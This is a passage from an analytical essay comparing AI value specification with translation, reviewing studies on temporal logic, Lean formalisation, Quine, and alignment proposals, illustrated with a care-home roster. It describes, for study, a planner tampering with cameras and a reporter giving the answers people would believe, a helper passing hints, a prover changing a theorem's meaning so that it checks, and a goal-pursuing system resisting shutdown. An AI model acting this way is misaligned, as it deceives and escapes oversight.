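| If a resident rings, a carer comes at the next step | This applies whenever she rings | It applies only at the first step, because the formula has no "always" |
| A resident waits until a carer comes | Perhaps nobody ever comes | A carer must come at some point |
| A resident waits until a carer comes | She must stop waiting when the carer comes | She may carry on waiting afterwards |

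Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. English speakers rarely need the word because they understand "if she rings, someone comes" as a general rule. "Until" causes trouble because its exact meaning in the logic differs from its ordinary one. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of no cookie until the homework is done. A parent who makes that rule doesn't guarantee that the homework will get done, but the formula requires it.

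People who study these errors can also make them. One common wrong answer combined two operators to give "the red light is always on, until it is off". Greenman and colleagues describe this formula as unsatisfiable, meaning that no sequence of events could make it true. But under the usual definition, "*x* until *y*" is true if *y* is true at the first step, whatever *x* is, so a light that is off at the start satisfies the formula.

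Error rates were no lower in a later survey of specialists. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people at or connected with a 2023 symposium on a version of the logic for processes that end. About 20% of the respondents' descriptions of formulas were wrong, as were 34% of the formulas they wrote. One question used the formula "always, at the next step, red". If time goes on forever, the light must be red from the second step onwards. If the process ends, nothing can satisfy the formula, because the last step has no next step. An engineer who wrote "at every step, a carer is on duty at the next step" for a single morning shift would therefore have required something impossible.

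A specification usually contains many formulas. If a reader has a 15% chance of misreading each one, independently of the others, her chance of reading all ten in a short specification correctly is about one in five:

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

These results are probably too pessimistic for everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misunderstandings, and participants had little help from software. On the other hand, the formulas were very short, and the English described coloured lights or a toy locomotive, so participants didn't first have to decide what a word like "dignity" meant.

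### Predicting what a specification allows

A checker can read every formula correctly and still approve a bad specification because she has overlooked something it permits. Suppose a player must carry the flag home to win a game of capture the flag, but the specification only requires the player to reach the flag within twenty moves and avoid every opponent. Both requirements are clear, but a player could meet them by reaching the flag and standing there.

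*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice such things. STL is short for signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can also express times and quantities, such as "between steps 5 and 10, stay at least two squares away". The 62 participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game with rules for the blue team's movements. For each map, they chose one of three answers: every plan that followed the rules would win, no plan could follow the rules, or some plan could follow them and lose. Each participant saw 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

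The participants were right 45% of the time on average, and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would expect to be right about 33% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would expect to be right about 50% of the time, slightly more often than the participants were.

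For each case, some participants saw a formula, others a decision tree, and others near-English wording, with words in place of symbols and set out on separate, indented lines. The format did not significantly affect their accuracy, although people preferred the near-English version. So unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty. The home might therefore gain little from rewriting its rules in plain English, unless the new version also makes it easier to see what the rules allow.

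Participants were biased towards approving specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. If a nurse rejects a good rule, the engineer loses an afternoon, but if a nurse approves a bad one, residents may be the ones who discover the fault.

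People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves most familiar were very confident, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. That is too few experts to measure their accuracy precisely, but the result gives the home a reason not to treat an expert's confidence as evidence that the expert is right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers claiming that temporal logic was easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone except the papers' own authors.

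Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, a follow-up whose title uses the same abbreviation, tried to make people examine the rules more thoroughly. Their approach relied on a difference between approving and rejecting a specification. If φ is the specification and τ is a route through the map, then

$$\text{valid: } \forall \tau\, (\tau \models \varphi \rightarrow \tau \text{ wins}) \qquad\qquad \text{invalid: } \exists \tau\, (\tau \models \varphi \wedge \tau \text{ loses})$$

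where τ ⊨ φ means that the route follows the rules. One losing route proves that a specification is bad, but no small number of winning routes proves that it's good. Two groups had to draw routes before they answered. They drew three winning routes if they wanted to approve the rules, or one losing route if they wanted to reject them. In one of these groups, software checked that each route followed the rules. A third group just answered.

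This time people chose between only two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The group that just answered averaged 62%, and the groups that drew routes averaged 66% and 67%, which is not a significant difference. Drawing took people about twice as long. The rise from 45% in the first study doesn't show that people got better at the task, since guessing alone accounts for much of it. The researchers also left out eight people who had given up.

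In the group without software checks, 34% of the drawn routes broke the rules, which means many people had misunderstood them. But when a specification was faulty, people who drew routes that followed it were more likely to give the wrong answer. Apparently, they had shown that the rules allowed a win but hadn't looked hard enough for a loss.

One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. A nurse could read the home's rules the same way, asking how a program might obey them and still leave someone in bed until noon. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers, auditors and others who look for loopholes for a living would do better than experts in logic. They did not find the earlier bias towards approval. How often people judged a specification correctly did not differ significantly between valid and invalid ones, so the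 bias may depend on how researchers present the task.

Checking was harder in these experiments than it would be at work in one respect, because participants had a single session and most had never used the logic before. A professional would have weeks and could run simulations. But it was also easier in another, because the researchers gave participants an exact definition of winning, so nobody had to work out what the blue team wanted. In the care home, the nurse would also have to know what the residents wanted.

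Later research has produced more proposals than results. People without training struggle to judge whether a formula matches a requirement, so *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain each part of the formulas they write, and considers drawing formulas as timelines. Timelines show what a formula allows, so they may be the more promising idea, given the results for near-English wording. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned test in which software engineers and language models would read the same five specifications in two formal languages, but it has no results yet.

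### When mathematicians check the translation

Mathematics comes close to having a settled source and checkers who are fluent in both languages, so it is a useful place to see how well checking works under those conditions. A published theorem is a finished text, and mathematicians can restate it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A shared library called Mathlib supplies the definitions. Some mathematicians read both Lean and mathematical prose well, so they are the kind of bilingual checkers the care home can't find.

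As Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is what the textbook's author meant. They audited five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Some translations had dropped a condition or half of a question. Others had contradictory assumptions, so the theorem was true but applied to no actual case.

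Some errors came from conventions in Lean's arithmetic. Its natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing any number by 0 also gives 0. Suppose the care home's engineer used this division rule to calculate the average wait of everyone who received a visit. On a morning when nobody received one, the average would be 0 minutes, the best possible score.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, a total that includes different versions of the same collections. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample. These figures aren't error rates, because the collections overlap and some findings are false alarms.

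One of the audit's own examples shows how hard the remaining judgments are. A textbook exercise concerns linear maps from a finite-dimensional space, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the theorem needs this condition. The Lean version is more general than the exercise, but it's still true. Mathlib accepts the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and the proof needs nothing more.

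Estimates of how often formal statements fail to match the prose vary with the collection and with who is judging. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited 161 program specifications that were meant to serve as a test's correct answers and flagged 80 of them at least once as having bugs, though a flag is weaker evidence than a confirmed error. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) notes that a leading translation system's reported accuracy was 97%, but fell to 67% when a Lean expert judged the translations. An expert who reads both languages can therefore find many errors that less laborious checks miss.

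Experts also make errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers from a leading pure mathematics journal. The team included mathematicians from a range of fields who had experience with Lean. They reviewed every statement in depth, looking for missing conditions, mishandled special cases and misunderstandings of the paper. Then they had AI systems audit the translations and checked the findings themselves. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 cases.

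These were mostly the easier translations. The team considered 207 papers and rated the difficulty of stating each main result in Lean from 1 to 5. Of the 50 they completed, 36 were rated 1 and none were rated 4 or 5. Mathlib still lacks the definitions needed to state theorems in some fields, including several areas of geometry. The 22% error rate therefore covers translations for which the target language was mostly adequate, and it counts only errors that remained after careful review by people who knew both languages.

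In another seven papers, the published theorem was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem includes a logarithm that becomes 0 when a certain quantity is 1, and the stated inequality then fails. The authors had assumed that the quantity was at least 2. An exact translation would also have been false, so Browning and colleagues added the assumption the authors presumably intended, and asked them when this was unclear.

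They were also surprised by how much mathematicians leave unsaid. Mathematicians in some fields rely on conventions that every specialist knows, such as which definition of the Fourier transform applies. The care home's residents do the same when they say "everyone". But a mathematician can usually say at once which definition she intended, while the families of the two women who lost their speech had no answer ready when the engineer asked about the soiled bed.

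Bilingual checkers don't always agree. For *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people independently judged Lean translations of university-level mathematical statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the pair. One original statement included the claim that a certain map preserves multiplication. The Lean version left this out because Lean guarantees it for any map of the type the translator had used. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. They understood the mathematics and the code, but disagreed about whether a translation must state what its readers can take for granted.

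The same study shows why a technical check is a poor substitute for these reviewers. An AI system that could test its output in Lean and correct it produced valid code for 198 of 227 statements, but reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198 had the wrong meaning. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the gain in valid code, but nearly half of that gain failed the researchers' test of meaning. The system had sometimes fixed errors in the code by changing what a statement meant.

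Newer systems do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their automatic test rejected 54 of the two systems' valid translations, but AI reviewers classed only four of these as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so people still need to confirm the result. If it holds up, translation errors in undergraduate mathematics may soon be rare, though we would learn little from this about texts whose writers haven't decided what they mean.

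The mathematicians' error rates don't apply directly to the care home, because research theorems are far more intricate than rules about washing, and a mistake about the number 0 may never matter in practice. But the comparison does separate two difficulties. First, the home lacks people who know both the residents' values and the notation. Finding or training them would help, as the expert who reduced 97% to 67% did. Second, even these people would overlook things and sometimes disagree about what a faithful version must include.

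Mathematicians can also discover a bad translation by trying to prove or disprove it. If a formal statement is false, someone may disprove it, and if it's too weak, its proof may be suspiciously short. Browning and colleagues told the AI auditors to look for these signs. By 2 October 2026, people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements, and nobody had found another mistranslation since the release in August. Optimizing a reward function gives no comparable warning, because the program will find a high-scoring roster whether or not the function matches what the residents value.

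## Checking a translation when nobody speaks both languages

The first outsider to translate a language has no bilingual checker to ask. In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist in this position, living among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. Quine thought she could produce a translation that works, which suggests that the care home might manage without a checker too. But he also thought she could equally have produced a very different translation, and that no fact would make either one correct.

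### Rabbits and rabbit stages

A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", says "Gavagai" herself when other rabbits appear, and sees whether people agree. She can also identify their words for "and", "or" and "not" by noting when they accept or reject combinations of such sentences. But most sentences aren't tied to a visible event, so she has to split them into words and guess an English equivalent for each word.

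Different guesses about what a word means can fit equally well. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbits or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points at one also points at the other. A linguist could ask, "Is this the same rabbit as that?", but first she would have to decide which local words mean "the same". The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that another workable set of guesses turns her question into "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" People will say yes on exactly the same occasions under either translation, so she can't use their answers to choose between the two.

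Quine made a stronger claim about whole sentences. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) states it in terms of translation manuals, which pair every foreign sentence with an English one. Two manuals could each fit all the evidence, yet pair the same foreign sentence with English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent. The linguist could use either manual throughout, but she would go wrong if she alternated between them. More evidence wouldn't help, because on Quine's view there is no fact about which manual is right.

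Quine thought that even a bilingual could not show that one translation is uniquely correct. Two bilinguals could speak both languages in exactly the same way and still translate between them differently. Each could defend her own translations, but neither would know a fact that a linguist working without a bilingual had missed. If Quine is right, ordinary translation, like value specification, has no checker who can confirm the one correct meaning, so the two differ less than they seem to.

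Clients rarely need that much from a checker, however. A lawyer who compares the Dutch contract with the English one has to judge whether the parties will owe each other the same things under both, and she can be right about this even if Quine is right that meaning is indeterminate. Bostrom found no good argument for or against Quine's thesis, but he suspected that the degree of indeterminacy is low.

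Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's thought experiment in the 1970s, argued that an interpreter can't work out what people mean without also working out what they believe. To do either, she has to assume that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. This assumption, the principle of charity, rules out translation manuals that make people talk nonsense. Davidson accepted that some choice between manuals would remain, but he thought it as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

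An engineer who interpreted the residents charitably would assume that they mostly want sensible things and go about getting them sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to do much the same by giving a machine a few normative assumptions. But the interpreter decides what counts as sensible. Suppose a resident would rather miss breakfast than let anyone else make her bed. A charitable engineer might conclude that she is worried about clean sheets, and so replace an unusual value with a familiar one. If the linguist and a speaker disagree about a rabbit, they can look at it again, but the engineer and the resident have nothing similar to look at when they disagree about what she values.

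### When rival readings lead to different actions

Roman Leventov, who proposed the two-way version of the comparison between alignment and translation, at first cited Quine in his essay. A commenter objected that Quine's argument makes no difference to how anyone outwardly behaves, and Leventov agreed and deleted the paragraph. He compared the argument to the idea that we live in a simulation, which nobody can prove or disprove. He thought Quine's argument showed only that nobody could be completely certain an AI system was safe, which was already obvious.

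The objection is convincing for conversation, because a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" will still bring back a rabbit when the cook asks for one. But the care home's program has to act on its interpretation of what people want, and interpretations that fit all of someone's behaviour can lead it to take opposite actions.

A translation manual can be useful without being correct. Bostrom imagines software that translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The software would still be very useful, because a secretary who knew about the prefix could delete it. The carer who supposedly values −*R* and pursues it perversely is a similar case, because the two reversals cancel out. But a machine that helped the carer pursue −*R* competently would remove only one of the reversals.

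### A fluent model and no bilingual human

A checker may also be missing simply because nobody has learned both languages. In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a case using Klingon, the language of an alien people in *Star Trek*. Real Klingon has a dictionary and some fluent human speakers, but his version has neither. In his example, we have plenty of text in both English and Klingon, but no passages paired with their translations. A language model trained on both becomes fluent in each, so it has presumably learned much of what a translator would need.

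Christiano wanted a way to train the model to explain Klingon to an English speaker as well as it could. Where English has no equivalent, a good answer might be that the word names a small animal, probably something like a frog. He doubted that existing methods of translating without matched texts could produce explanations that convey uncertainty like this.

Human feedback fails because a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better. She can reward the one that sounds more convincing, but a made-up explanation may sound as convincing as an accurate one.

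Debate doesn't easily solve the problem either. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. It works best when the debaters can break their disagreement into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. Suppose one debater claims that *qapla* means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". Each can cite passages containing the word, but every passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it they must first agree on what the rest of the passage means. The debaters may also be unable to cite their evidence, just as someone fluent in Spanish can't list the conversations from which she learned a word.

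Back-translation looks more promising, because it needs only someone who can compare two English texts. A commenter on *Alignment as Translation* imagined a version for AI in which one system follows instructions in a game world, a second watches and reports what the first did, and a person rewards both if the report matches the instructions. The commenter expected the first system to write the instructions somewhere in the game, where the second could copy them.

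Christiano's own proposal adds a helper model, which explains Klingon phrases in English. A person reads a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and guesses which word comes next. Researchers can check each guess against the real text, so they can train the helper to improve people's guesses without knowing any Klingon. People then use the trained helper to judge proposed translations, and their judgments become the reward for training a translator.

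A commenter pointed out that the helper could cheat. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can supply that word, or claim the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person guesses correctly but learns nothing about what the passage means. To prevent this, training has to favour helpers that honestly explain words over those that pass on hints. Christiano had no credible way to do this in general and called the proposal a vague hope. He thought a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain terms might be enough for translation itself.

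The care home would face a version of this problem if it trained a reward model on residents' ratings instead of writing a reward function by hand. A nurse could learn to read a rule that deducts 5 points for an unwanted carer, but nobody can yet read a large neural network's representation of dignity that way.

### Two reporters with the same marks

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses a similar problem with cameras in place of Klingon. A model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor's internal state may contain the fact that the footage is false, because it needs such facts to predict the footage. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the paper, *ARC's first technical report*, describes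 the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The researchers would train a second model, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions in English, such as whether a carer came to room 9 of the care home. They hope the reporter will become a direct translator, which puts into words what the predictor has represented. But it could instead become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage.

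| Morning | What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visit | A carer came | A carer | Yes | Yes |
| Missed visit | Nobody came | An empty corridor | No | No |
| Replayed footage | Nobody came | Yesterday's carer | No | Yes |

People can supply correct answers only for mornings they understand, such as the first two, and both reporters answer correctly on those. Adding the third morning to the training data could make things worse, because a labeller who believed the footage would mark the simulator right and the direct translator wrong.

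Training may also favour the simulator because it is easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator seems to need only the footage. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage, and describes that situation. Its answers depend on the internal state without reporting anything in it.

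Standard RLHF trains a reward model to predict what raters will say, which is the human simulator's task. Whether this matters depends partly on what values are. On the discovery view, the model would copy every mistake that residents make about their own values. On the decision view, a good simulation of what residents would decide might be all the home needs, provided they are informed. If residents wrongly believe that a carer visits room 9 every morning, a simulation of their approval will include that error on either view.

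### Improving a dictionary by using it

A nurse could expose the simulator by walking to room 9 and looking. In his debate with Wentworth, Rohin Shah relied on roughly this kind of check. He suggested building systems that act slowly and have an undo button, which he thought would eliminate about 95% of the problems. People would start with tasks they could check quickly and give a system more freedom as they came to trust it. They could also use it to design a successor with fewer faults, perhaps eliminating 99% of the problems, and repeat the process.

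Wentworth compared this to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translation. If the request comes out slightly wrong, the help will too. For instance, "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" might get almost the same answers for a long time, then different ones in some important case. He argued that no clever use of the dictionary can correct its errors without another source of correct translations.

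Shah conceded that his plan doesn't get around this on the first attempt, but he thought the results could be the other source. People can try the system, see whether it did what they wanted, and unplug it and start again if it didn't. Wentworth replied that the worst errors are rare, so people will seldom see them in testing.

A calculation shows how much this depends on rarity. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of mornings, independently of one another, the chance that it does not appear in *n* mornings is

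$$(1-p)^n$$

A fault that affects one morning in twenty has a 99% chance of appearing within ninety days, but one that affects one morning in a thousand has only a 31% chance of appearing within a year.

Somebody also has to recognise the fault. A traveller who asks for soup and gets soap will correct her dictionary immediately, but someone who signs a mistranslated contract may not find out until a dispute years later. Residents of the care home would soon complain about late washes, but they might never notice that the reward function rewards slow washes, because a program that always chose the slowest carer could appear to value gentleness.

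The two also disagreed about whether repeated improvement would get far. Wentworth thought most of the value of automation comes from handling rare cases, so a system that solves 95% of the problems might provide only a tenth of the value. That system might help its designers reach 96%, and the next one 96.5%. Shah's intuition was that progress would be faster, but he said he had no good arguments for it. He also noticed that his view seems to rule out asking a system for anything completely new unless a person is there to confirm the result. He thought this was wrong but couldn't say why. Wentworth still considered the strategy worth trying, as long as nobody depended too heavily on it without a reliable way to check whether it was working.

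Shah also objected that the comparison with translation leaves out optimisation. If a system merely misunderstood an instruction, people could turn it off when it started doing something strange, so he wouldn't argue for AI risk on that basis alone. A system that pursues a goal may stop them from turning it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Wentworth agreed that optimisation is enough to make a capable system dangerous but denied that it is necessary. A confusing control panel at a nuclear silo pursues no goal, but someone who misreads it could still do irreversible harm. He added that errors might be harder to find in a system that doesn't optimise, because it won't seek out the gaps in its instructions.

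### Translation without matched texts

Researchers have built software that translates between English and French, and between the programming languages Python and Java, without matched examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues ask in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) when this is possible for languages with much less in common. Their motivating case is sperm whale communication.

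Two tiny collections of sentences illustrate the method. The English ones are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals), and the Welsh ones are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* matches "eat" because each appears in every sentence of its language. *Siarc* matches "sharks" because each is the only word that appears twice in a single sentence. *Eog* appears with *siarc*, so it must be salmon, which leaves *bennog* for herring. The translation is roughly right and requires no knowledge of Welsh.

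In general, the method considers many possible translators, applies each to all the source texts, and keeps the one whose output is most plausible. If ρ(*y*) is the plausibility of an English text *y*, and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the English that translator θ produces for source text *x*, it chooses

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

A language model can supply ρ. Plausibility is a stricter test than it may seem, because the sentences have to make sense together. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty translator writes "ocean basin" where a whale meant "reef". The next sentence mentions a lot of sea turtles, which are unlikely to be in an ocean basin. The translator could also replace "sea turtles" with something that fits, but each such change could create an absurdity elsewhere.

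To define accuracy, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both languages, and count how often the chosen translator disagrees with her. In their first model, each language consists of facts linking pairs of things, like the sentences about sharks. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

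Here the target language can name *n* things and the source language *r* of them, *m* is the number of source sentences, and *d* is the average number of links per thing. The agreement α is 1 if the two languages link the same things and close to 0 if their links are almost unrelated. More sentences reduce the second term but not the first, so some errors may remain however much text there is. Halving α quadruples the first term, but that term falls as *d* rises, so a language with more links per thing needs less agreement.

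Their second model drops the assumption that the source language has any grammar. It relies on both languages leaving out the same kinds of nonsense, such as talk of dying three times tomorrow. The error then depends on the number of bits needed to describe a translator, relative to the amount of source text. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of possible translators no method can do much better.

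These results show that accurate translation can be possible without anyone who speaks both languages, but they come from artificial languages. One experiment had nine things in one language and ten in the other. The bounds also don't account for how long the search for the best translator would take. Real animals may not have languages rich enough for this approach to help, as another commenter on *Alignment as Translation* suspected. If each call is a fixed signal for a whole message, there is little structure to match.

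The results also don't fully explain how people would know that they had succeeded. Millions of fluent, consistent translations would be a good sign. But if the translator's output as a whole closely matched the range of plausible English, people could predict that output well even if the translations were wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

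Three years later, some of the same researchers proposed a test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025). The software translates an exchange one piece at a time, and the researchers check how often the English pieces make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents fluent sentences without regard to the source should do no better than chance, because it translates each piece without access to the earlier ones. They tried this on human languages with little data and on invented languages. For the human languages, where they also had correct translations, the shuffle scores correlated highly with standard measures of accuracy.

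The test is good at catching invented content, but it could miss a consistent mistake. If a translator swapped the names of two residents throughout the carers' log, the entries would still make sense in order, but each woman's refusals would be applied to the other.

### Meaning as what a listener comes to believe

AI systems that learn to cooperate can develop a private code. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied a game in which two simulated cars, unable to see each other, must cross paths without colliding. The cars exchange lists of numbers whose use they learned in training. The researchers note that nobody speaks both this code and English, so they counted two messages as meaning the same thing if both led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

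To score an English phrase *z*′ as a translation of a coded message *z*, they measure how far apart those beliefs are, on average:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big)\,\big]$$

Here β(*z*, *X<sub>b</sub>*) is the set of probabilities that a listener in situation *X<sub>b</sub>* should assign to the speaker's possible situations after hearing *z*. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

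They could instead have matched messages by what listeners do, but they give an example of how this can go wrong. One language names three shapes individually, while the other can only say "few sides" or "many sides". The listener must pull one of two levers, depending on whether the shape is large or small. "Many" is the more truthful translation of "hexagon", but in this game "few" is the only word sure to make her pull the right lever. A translator trained on results would therefore tell her something false. Shah's suggestion to judge a system by whether it did what people wanted has the same weakness if people also use the system to learn what is going on.

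Truthful translation costs little in lost performance, at least in simple games. Andreas and colleagues prove that if *q* is at most *D*, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then players who rely on the translator lose at most

$$\sqrt{2D}$$

on average, compared with players who share a language. A *D* of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1, while a *D* of 0.5 guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that the listener chooses the best action given her beliefs.

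In the driving game, the method beat the alternatives but lost a lot of information. A statistical model of a human listener had to use a translated message to guess which of two situations the car had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that people had written. The method worked better in games about naming colours and birds.

### Which assumptions hold for values

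The mermaid stands for a correct translation that exists whether or not anyone knows it. The discovery view likewise assumes that residents' values contain a correct answer to every question, while the decision view assumes this only for questions that residents have settled. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that when whales discuss a sense English has no words for, their mermaid will sometimes offer only "something about echolocation". A mermaid who knew the families perfectly might have to answer the question about the soiled bed with "something they haven't decided".

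The theory also assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates. If the engineer considers only Markov rewards and leaves the first choice out of the state, no candidate expresses the agreement between rooms 4 and 9. The method would then return the most plausible wrong candidate, with no sign that it is wrong.

Value specification has more common ground to rely on than whale translation does. The residents have similar bodies, a language and much of their upbringing in common with the people whose writing trained the model, while whales have none of these in common with them. A model that has learned what people plausibly want could easily rule out the interpretation that a resident loves to wait. But it also favours common values over rare ones, so it could misread the woman who insists on making her own bed, just as a charitable engineer might. She may also have said only a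 few sentences about the subject, which is much less evidence than a population of whales could provide.

In the examples about sea life, we can check a translation largely against facts. Turtles live near reefs regardless of what a whale thinks, so a wrong translation eventually contradicts a fact. Neither "Privacy matters more than comfort" nor its reverse contradicts a fact of this kind. A person's other judgments constrain the translation somewhat, because it would be strange to put privacy first and never close a door. But people's answers about values are often inconsistent, so an inconsistency may come from the person rather than the translation.

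Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance can be lost in simplified games where the reward is already defined. The engineer doesn't have a defined reward, because that is what she is trying to write.

### Fluent models and trustworthy checkers

A language model might be the bilingual checker that the care home lacks. Current models write fluent English, code and temporal logic, and the newest make few apparent errors when translating undergraduate mathematics. But a checker must also judge correctly whether a translation keeps the meaning, and a model's fluency is poor evidence that it can. Translation software has long produced hallucinations, which *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes as fluent output that is partly or wholly unrelated to the source. The paper adds that more varied training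 data may make a model more fluent without making its translations more accurate.

Texts less precise than mathematics leave more for the translator to decide. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, would agree more when turning five verbal accounts into programs if the accounts were written as labelled instructions (what to hold fixed, what to change, which way the result should go) instead of connected prose. Each program was a set of 11 equations in a restricted format, and other software compared the programs by changing their inputs and recording how the outputs changed.

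The instructions did not have the predicted effect. Panossian had set 27 criteria in advance and evaluated each four times, in two stages and with two methods of analysis. The results passed only 19 of these 108 evaluations, although one measure of similarity did improve. When the software compared one model's programs with the other's, programs for the same account were more similar than programs for different accounts only about half the time, as would happen by chance. The scores ranged from 0.469 to 0.523, and Panossian had required 0.80.

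This is one preprint by one author, and neither model is among the strongest now available. Each program came from a single request, with no chance for the model to revise it, and the restricted format may have forced choices that ordinary code would not. The study measured agreement between programs, so it can't show which, if any, was faithful. Still, two models given the same words can apparently write fluent programs that behave very differently. The student programmers who coded a speed limit also wrote programs that behaved differently from one another.

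Agreement between two models would not be enough to validate a checker either, because models that learned from much the same text may share a misreading, as the two Dutch translators did with *eventueel*. Besides her fluency, a client trusts a human bilingual because she learned each language among people who corrected her, other bilinguals can review her work, and, if she is a sworn translator, she is legally responsible for what she certifies. A model has no such responsibility. If its training rewarded explanations that people found convincing, its assurance that a reward function respects dignity may be a human simulator's answer.

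The home could still test how far to trust a particular model. The engineer could plant known faults in a reward function, such as the one that rewards slow washes, and count how many the model finds. She could also have the model predict which of two mornings a resident would reject, and then ask the resident. If the model did well on both tests, the home would have some reason to trust it in similar cases. The tests can't cover faults that nobody in the building would recognise, which are the ones that distinguish a direct translator from a simulator.

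A model that can't confirm that a translation is correct may still help find gaps in the original. Panossian cites 2025 work by Jia and colleagues, who used the range of programs generated from a problem description to find and repair its ambiguities. The engineer could ask for twenty reward functions based on the manager's sentence and run each on a year of simulated mornings. Where the rosters differ, either some of the functions are wrong or the sentence doesn't specify what to do. She can ask the residents about those mornings without trusting any of the functions.
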